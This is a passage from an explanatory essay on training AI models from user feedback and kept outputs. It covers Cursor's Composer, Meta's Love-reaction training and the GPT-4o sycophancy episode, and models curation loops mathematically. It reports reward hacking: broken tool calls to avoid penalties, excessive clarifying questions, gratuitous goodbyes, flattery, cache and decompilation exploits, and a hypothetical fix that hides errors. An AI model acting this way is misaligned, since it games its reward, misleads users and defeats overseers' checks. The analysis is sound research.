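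For its first attempt at the feature, GitHub trained a model only on edits that people had kept, taken from pull requests. Pull requests contain finished changes but omit abandoned edits and almost all cases where the right action was to change nothing. The model tended not to edit unfinished code and did worse than an ordinary language model. GitHub then recorded whole editing sessions from volunteers, and a model trained on those did better than the ordinary models.

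*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learned from editing sessions at Tencent. The system tracks the place where a programmer could have used a suggestion until the programmer moves elsewhere, then treats the code left there as the right answer. When the programmer rejects a suggestion and writes something else, the system gets an example of what the programmer wanted.

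Training on these examples raised the acceptance rate from 25.7% to 35.7%. The system also uses a second model to cut the code into pieces that a person can check in seconds, and these shorter suggestions may account for some of the rise, as Copilot's acceptance rates suggest. The examples may include unfinished code, because programmers sometimes switch to another file before they finish.

### Failures that training never counted

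Cursor applied the same approach to Composer, the model behind its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. In each cycle, the company collected billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, turned the users' responses into rewards and updated the model. It then tested the new version and released it if nothing had become much worse. An online course by Daily Dose of DS dates the account to March 2026. Cursor has since become Grok Build, according to Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

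An A/B test compared the new version of the agent with the old one on separate groups of users. The new version's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and its users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. It was also 10.3% faster, which could have reduced complaints by itself.

The training also produced two faults. One involved tool calls, which Composer often needs to make, for instance to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so they never earned a negative reward. Composer therefore learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

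An invented example shows why this raised the agent's reward. Suppose the agent gets 90% of 60 easy tasks right and 20% of 40 hard ones. A success earns 1 and a failure −1. The table compares attempting the hard tasks with making a broken call on each.

| | Hard tasks attempted | Broken calls, discarded | Broken calls, counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 62 | 54 | 54 |
| Recorded failures | 38 | 6 | 46 |
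| Recorded success rate | 62% | 90% | 54% |
| Total reward | 24 | 48 | 8 |

Discarding the broken calls doubles the total reward, although the agent completes eight fewer tasks. In this kind of training, a discarded example has the same effect as a reward of zero, so a broken call has a higher expected reward than any attempt with less than a 50% chance of success. Tab learned when to show nothing from the same incentive, but showing nothing was a reasonable choice there, whereas a broken call leaves the user's task undone. Cursor fixed the fault by counting broken calls as negative examples, which removes their advantage.

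The second fault came from a reward based partly on the agent's edits. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't penalize asking too many. Jackson and colleagues write that the number of edits would have fallen sharply if they had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

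Both faults are missing-data problems in which the model's behavior had come to determine which of its failures the reward counted. Inverse weighting could correct for this only while the agent still attempted some hard tasks, because positivity would fail if it attempted none. The fraction it attempted might change with every update.

Cursor could see the broken calls and the questions in its records, so it could change how it counted them. A company can't do the same when a model affects whether users report a problem, because it has no record of the problems they didn't report.

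The same mechanism complicates the headline result, because a larger share of an agent's edits will persist if it avoids risky ones, even if it gets less done. The A/B results don't include the number of edits each version made, so it's hard to tell how much of the 2.28% reflects better code.

### Love reactions

Users of Meta's chatbot can hold a finger on a message to add a heart, which Meta calls a "Love" reaction. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the chatbot to earn more of these reactions and called the method RLUF. They chose this signal partly because people who gave Love reactions were more likely to be using the chatbot a week later.

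Their reward model learned from a million messages, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation. A message with a Love reaction counted as positive and any other message as negative. The reward model therefore predicts the product of preference and propensity, with no attempt to separate them. The researchers included extra positives to bring them to 10% of the data. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly for Love reactions, the model's average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the measured change in reactions.

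The researchers then trained three versions of a large Llama model. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to a reward model for helpfulness and 0.3 to another for safety, but they differed in the weight on Love reactions. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Weight on Love reactions | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
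| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The 95% intervals are 0.7% to 18.7% for the smaller increase and about 19% to 37% for the larger. Reactions are so rare that a 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages.

Han and colleagues report a 16% loss of helpfulness under the heavier weight, although they write in the introduction that the method maintained helpfulness. A percentage is not very informative here, because these scores have no natural zero. Under the Bradley–Terry rule used to train the helpfulness model, a gap of 0.25 between two replies' scores means people would prefer the higher-scoring one about 56% of the time. That is a modest loss, but it is large relative to the gain of 28 hearts per 100,000 messages.

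The version with the heaviest weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye in every reply. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. Han and colleagues treat this as reward hacking, where the model exploits a flaw in the reward.

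The goodbyes probably explain little of the increase. If an extra 2.1% of messages contained "bye" and received hearts at twice the usual rate, total reactions would rise by only about 2%. Most of the gain must have come from something less obvious, perhaps the more cheerful tone the researchers noticed. The largest increases were in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship.

The reward model kept predicting reactions fairly well. For the most heavily weighted version, its average prediction rose by 33%, close to the actual rise of 28%. The main problem was that hearts don't measure everything people want from a chatbot. For instance, Han and colleagues found that the reward model was bad at telling factual replies from non-factual ones.

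The two versions trained for Love reactions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, while Composer had learned to ask too many. The difference comes from how each reward treated missing feedback. Composer's reward ranked a question above an edit that the user rejected, so asking was the safe choice. RLUF's reward model counted every message without a Love reaction as negative, so asking a question usually meant missing a chance to get one. Neither reward measured whether the user needed the question.

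A later report from Meta is more sceptical of such signals. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, developed 15 versions of a model for chatting with fictional characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict several user signals, including whether the user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. They concluded that these models were "unsuitable for direct optimization in online RL", for four reasons:

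- Users often skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the models favoured long answers over questions.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common.
- The ratio of positive to negative feedback varies between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can score well by recognising the use instead of judging the reply.
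- The models gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

The third reason is that the problem of uneven propensities, seen earlier with the portraits and diagrams, also arises in a deployed product. Nie and colleagues instead based the main reward on comparisons by trained annotators, and used predictions of whether a user would continue or give a thumbs-up only as extra scores when choosing among candidate replies for the training data.

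The annotators' comparisons did not prevent every failure. For the twelfth version, a reward model trained on user conversations scored the new replies higher 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In a live test, one measure of engagement barely changed and the other fell by 2.9%. The researchers blame overfitting to the reward model, so the result is not clear evidence against user signals in particular. They now aim to keep such win rates below 65%. Seven of the eight publicly released versions increased engagement, but people can spend more time with a chatbot without being better off.

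### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down in ChatGPT

ChatGPT developed a similar problem even though its training used dislikes as well as likes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a 25 April 2025 update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

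The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, involving memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. The company didn't isolate the effect of each change, so the episode is weaker evidence about thumbs data than people sometimes assume. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said more bluntly that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

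The update's standard evaluations looked good before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but the company followed the users' feedback and released it. Its A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The ratings could hardly expose flattery, because a model that flatters people to win their approval will also get good ratings from them.

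### Would users notice?

Jackson and colleagues at Cursor accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model learns from real users, but argue that it is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will object, so each attempted hack works like a bug report. Models also sometimes recognise a simulated environment and try tricks there to get a better reward, as Cursor's Federico Cassano explains in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

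The ChatGPT episode gives this argument some support. The A/B test, which used a smaller group of users, did not reveal the fault. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, and by Sunday it knew from monitoring, including user feedback, that something was wrong.

Cursor's own examples are less convincing. The users who got questions instead of edits may well have been annoyed, but the reward didn't reflect that. The company found the problem by monitoring how often the agent edited code, and it could have monitored a simulation in the same way.

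Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes simulated tasks in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one case it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a programming interface. The company caught both hacks with automated monitoring tools. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) also describes a model that began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments during training on simulated tasks, so the company added rewards for better behaviour. These cases show that simulated tasks can expose faults without any users, but not whether they expose them sooner than real use does.

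Feedback from real users is most helpful for finding faults they can see, such as a tool that fails or an agent that won't edit. Users are less likely to notice a security hole, an error that appears only under heavy use, or a false answer to a question they couldn't have answered themselves. Flattery is even harder to catch, because the users best placed to report it may enjoy it. Composer typically received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but many bugs take longer to appear.

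Suppose an agent can fix a bug in two ways. The first fix works 80% of the time, and when it fails the program crashes, so users keep only the 80% that work. The second fix hides error messages. It works only 60% of the time, but users notice just a quarter of the failures within an hour, so they keep the 60% that work and another 30% that don't. A reward for kept fixes would favour the second, by 90% to 80%, and more users would only make the agent learn this faster.

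Users who give up on a product are also missing from the data. Cassano points out that people won't use a bad model and so won't give it feedback, which is why Cursor used simulations to make the model good before training it on real sessions. Similarly, when someone leaves after a serious failure, their last session may contain only one dissatisfied message, or no feedback at all.

A developer can find some of these faults by having experts examine a random sample of the outputs that users kept. In the example, a careful reviewer would find no failures among 100 kept fixes of the first kind and about 33 among 100 of the second. But such reviews are slow compared with a five-hour training cycle, and their results go out of date as the model changes.

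## What happens when each new model is trained on kept outputs

Developers who train on kept outputs usually do so more than once. People choose among the outputs of each new model, the outputs they keep become the next training set, and the small effects of selection add up. Some kept outputs also end up on the web, where other developers collect them, so this cycle can happen without anyone planning it.

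### Many rounds of the same choice

When people choose from very large grids, each round multiplies an output's probability by its weight, exp r(x), and divides by the average weight, as in the one-round formula of Ferbach and colleagues. After t rounds,

p_t(x) ∝ p₀(x) × exp(t × r(x)).

In the earlier example, the model starts with equal numbers of watercolours and sketches, and a watercolour has twice the weight of a sketch. The odds in favour of watercolours then double every round, though they grow more slowly with smaller grids.

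| Rounds of training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watercolours, grids of four | 50% | 63% | 74% | 83% |
| Watercolours, very large grids | 50% | 67% | 80% | 89% |
| Average weight, very large grids | 1.50 | 1.67 | 1.80 | 1.89 |
| Variance of the weight, very large grids | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

The gains shrink because selection needs differences to work on. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average weight rises each round by at least

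(K − 1)/K × (variance of the weight) / (highest weight),

where K is the size of the choice set. The average can't rise forever, so the variance must fall to zero. The model ends up producing only the highest-reward outputs that the first model could produce, in the proportions in which the first model produced them. Two kinds of watercolour that people like equally would both survive, but a style that the first model never produced can't appear, however much people would enjoy it. The proof assumes that every new model reproduces its training data exactly. A real model, trained on limited data, could also lose a rare style by chance.

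The researchers tried this on the photographs of CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes. In each round, their model made 50,000 images, and a program simulating users picked 2,500 of them for training. When the simulated users liked airplanes, the output collapsed towards airplanes over ten rounds. In a second experiment, they liked any image that a classifier could label with confidence, whatever its class. The proportions of the classes still became more and more uneven, because the classifier's confidence varies between classes. An uneven propensity could also skew the proportions.

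### Adding reference data

Developers can counteract the collapse by mixing the same reference data, either human-made or generated by the first model, into every round of training. When Ferbach and colleagues used real photographs for two-thirds of each training set, the classes stayed roughly even. The average reward rose at first and then levelled off.

The more reference data the developer adds to gain this stability, the less people's choices affect the model. For example, if the reference data is half watercolours and half sketches, and the grids are very large, the model settles at 91% watercolours when reference data makes up 10% of each training set, 64% when it makes up half, and 52% when it makes up 90%.

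Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) proved in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* that, without reference data, the outcome can depend on a tiny difference in reward. If people like watercolours and sketches equally, each stays at half of the output. If watercolours have 1% more weight, they eventually take over completely, but they make up only 73% of the output after 100 rounds. When half of the training data is reference data, the same advantage never takes watercolours beyond 50.3%.

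Zhao and colleagues also proved that the loop settles on a single outcome if the share of reference data exceeds (K − 1)/K, which is 75% for grids of four. This threshold approaches 100% as grids grow, but for infinitely large grids, any amount of reference data is enough under fairly mild conditions. The threshold therefore probably comes from the method of proof rather than from the loop's behavior.

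### Saboteurs and minorities

Some of the people choosing may want the model to get worse. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, imagine a company that hires people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform. They show that the average reward is guaranteed to keep rising if the saboteurs' weights are positively correlated with those of honest users, but not if the correlation is negative.

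In one CIFAR-10 experiment, simulated users preferred classes in a fixed order, with airplanes first. An algorithm then reversed 20% of the comparisons between images, choosing the ones that would do the most damage. The model came to produce mostly images from the least popular classes. Reversing a random 20% did less harm, though the results varied a lot between runs. Adding real photographs brought the output closer to the mix of classes in the photographs, but no closer to what users preferred.

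Wei and Zhang acknowledge that filtering out suspicious choices risks also removing the honest choices of a minority. The mathematics represents a saboteur who picks sketches in the same way as someone who likes sketches.

*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* by Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) is about minorities. In their model, each choice comes from one of two groups with different tastes. They prove that both groups' favourites can survive indefinitely without any reference data, in shares close to the groups' sizes. This requires very large choice sets, a strong preference in each group for its own favourites, and a steady decline in everything that neither group favours.

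The minority's favourites survive because, when few sketches remain, the people who like sketches all choose from those few, so each sketch is more likely to be picked.

Applying the formula to the watercolour example shows how much the conditions matter. Suppose a share q of users prefer watercolours to sketches by m to one, and everyone else prefers sketches by m to one. With very large grids, the final share of watercolours is

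(q(m + 1) − 1) / (m − 1),

or 0% or 100% if the formula gives a value outside that range. If 70% of users prefer watercolours by ten to one, the model settles at 74% watercolours. If they prefer them by only two to one, sketches disappear. The table shows how large the minority must be for its favourite to survive.

| Outputs in each choice set | 2 | 4 | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences of two to one | 50% | 42% | 33% |
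| Preferences of ten to one | 50% | 30% | 9% |

With pairs, no minority is large enough, because only pairs with one picture of each kind affect the result, and the majority's favourite wins most of those. The theorem is therefore little reassurance about data like Pick-a-Pic's, where people choose between two pictures.

Falahati and colleagues also found that a minority can be too small to keep a model's outputs varied. After 25 rounds on CIFAR-10, they measured the variety of classes by entropy, which is 0 if the model produces only one class and 2.30 if it produces all ten equally. Two equal groups gave 1.10 and five equal groups gave 1.69, but a 30–70 split gave only 0.04, about the same as a single group.

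A small language model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, was also retrained for 30 rounds on its own answers. Selecting answers only for helpfulness made the model less safe, and selecting only for safety made it less helpful. Alternating between the two at random kept both scores competitive and the wording more varied.

Zhao and colleagues also allow for differences in taste, but in their model without reference data, only the outputs with the highest average weight survive. Their result differs from Falahati and colleagues' because they give each picture in a grid its own random variation, as if a different person had judged each one. Falahati and colleagues apply one group's taste to the whole grid, which is closer to what happens when one user picks from four pictures.

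### Tastes that follow the model

People's tastes may also change as they see more of a model's output. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, published in October 2026, Wei, Xie and colleagues assume that users' preferences shift slightly each round towards the new model's average output. Without reference data, an output with a large enough early lead then becomes the only one the model produces, and users come to prefer it. A company that looked only at user satisfaction would not notice a problem, although a different start could have led the same users to prefer something else.

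The proof covers only cases where one class has a very large lead. With ten unrelated classes, it applies if the model already produces one class more than 87.5% of the time and users' preferences are close to that class. The experiments again used CIFAR-10, and the model started with about 10% of each class. Users who initially preferred airplanes got more than 95% airplanes by round 20, and those who initially preferred cats were led to cats.

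These runs are weak evidence about changing tastes. The simulated users strongly preferred one class from the start, and their preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round, or at most 18% over the whole experiment. Fixed preferences would probably have produced much the same collapse. The researchers found that changing the rate of drift mainly affected how fast preferences moved.

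With 90% reference data, the classes stayed close to even from both starting points. Wei and colleagues also prove that enough reference data leads to the same outcome from any starting point. With the sharpness of choice used in the experiments, the proof applies only if fewer than one in ten billion training examples come from the model. The experiments suggest that far less reference data is enough, but they don't establish the minimum.

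The choice of reference data matters as well as the amount. In one experiment, the researchers wanted four of the ten classes to each make up at least 8% of the output. When half the training data was reference data, spread evenly over the ten classes, all four were below 8% after 20 rounds. A mix designed for these four classes kept them all above 8%, with reference data making up only a third of the training data. This mix cost slightly more overall, because the researchers had assumed that pictures of these classes were expensive to collect.

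*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that train on each other's outputs. In a simulation with strongly linked models, giving the first model more human-selected data increased its own reward but lowered the other's. The paper also gives a worked example in which more selection lowers the reward of the model that receives it. However, the loop in that example never settles, because each exchange between the two models multiplies one part of the error by about −1.6. The paper's formula applies only to loops that settle, so the example doesn't establish that selection can have this effect.

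### Propensity over many rounds

All of these results treat whatever drives people's choices as preference, and most assume that people see every candidate. Below, we use the same kind of model to derive the effect of an uneven propensity, which none of the experiments above tested.

Suppose people keep only outputs they like, and decide about each one separately. The chance that they keep an output is e(x) P(y=1 | x), and training on the kept outputs multiplies its probability by this chance every round. If the propensity stays fixed,

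p_t(x) ∝ p₀(x) × [e(x) P(y=1 | x)]^t.

The propensity compounds just as preference does. In the portraits and diagrams example, people like 40% of portraits and 60% of diagrams, but they keep 20% of portraits and 6% of diagrams. The table assumes that the model can choose which to draw.

| Rounds of training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits, actual propensities | 50% | 77% | 92% | 97% |
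| Outputs that people like | 50% | 45% | 42% | 41% |
| Portraits, if propensities were equal | 50% | 40% | 31% | 23% |
| Outputs that people would like | 50% | 52% | 54% | 55% |

If users ask for a portrait or a diagram, the part of the propensity shared by all answers to a prompt still cancels, and only differences between answers to the same prompt compound.

With inverse weights based on an assumed propensity ê(x), the remaining error, e(x)/ê(x), also compounds. If the developer assumes a propensity of 0.2 for diagrams when the true value is 0.1, portraits make up 57% of the output after one round and 95% after ten. An error too small to reverse the order of the two kinds only slows the model's progress towards what people like. But when people like two kinds equally, any remaining error determines which one survives. With an error of 5% per round, one kind is about twice as common as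 the other after 14 rounds.

The closest published result comes from Zhao and colleagues. They add to each output's reward a random term that can depend on the output, and prove that with very large choice sets the loop converges to the outputs with the highest

exp r(x) × E[exp ε(x)],

where ε(x) is the random term. They interpret that term as variation in taste. Treating the second factor as propensity is a further step, but the mathematics is the same.

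A company's own filter can also prevent users from seeing an output. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025) model an owner who selects the training data before the public chooses among the new model's outputs. They conclude that if the two have no favourites in common, only the owner's favourites survive, and the public chooses among those. This result depends on their assumption that each new model copies the owner's selection exactly. If both selections carried over fully to the next round, their weights would multiply, and an output that the public strongly preferred could beat the owner's favourite. But if the filter blocked an output completely, public preference could not bring it back.

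Assuming a fixed propensity to save could overstate or understate how fast portraits take over. People who save pictures for their novelty may stop saving portraits once they see little else, which would slow the change. A gallery that promotes popular kinds of picture would speed it up, because people would see more of what the model already produces. Adding reference data to each training set limits the change but doesn't remove its cause. If half of each set is an even mix of portraits and diagrams, the model in the example settles at 69% portraits, and people like 46% of its output.

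In the CIFAR-10 and language-model experiments described here, programs made the choices, usually using a classifier or reward model, so the results don't show how fast propensity compounds among real users. A test would need to record what people kept over several rounds and separately ask a random sample of those people what they liked.

A developer would do best to start asking early, because each round of the loop leaves less of the data that a correction needs. In the example, only about 26 of every 1,000 images are diagrams after three rounds, and people keep one or two of those. Even with the right propensities, the developer could then learn very little from the log about how much people like diagrams.
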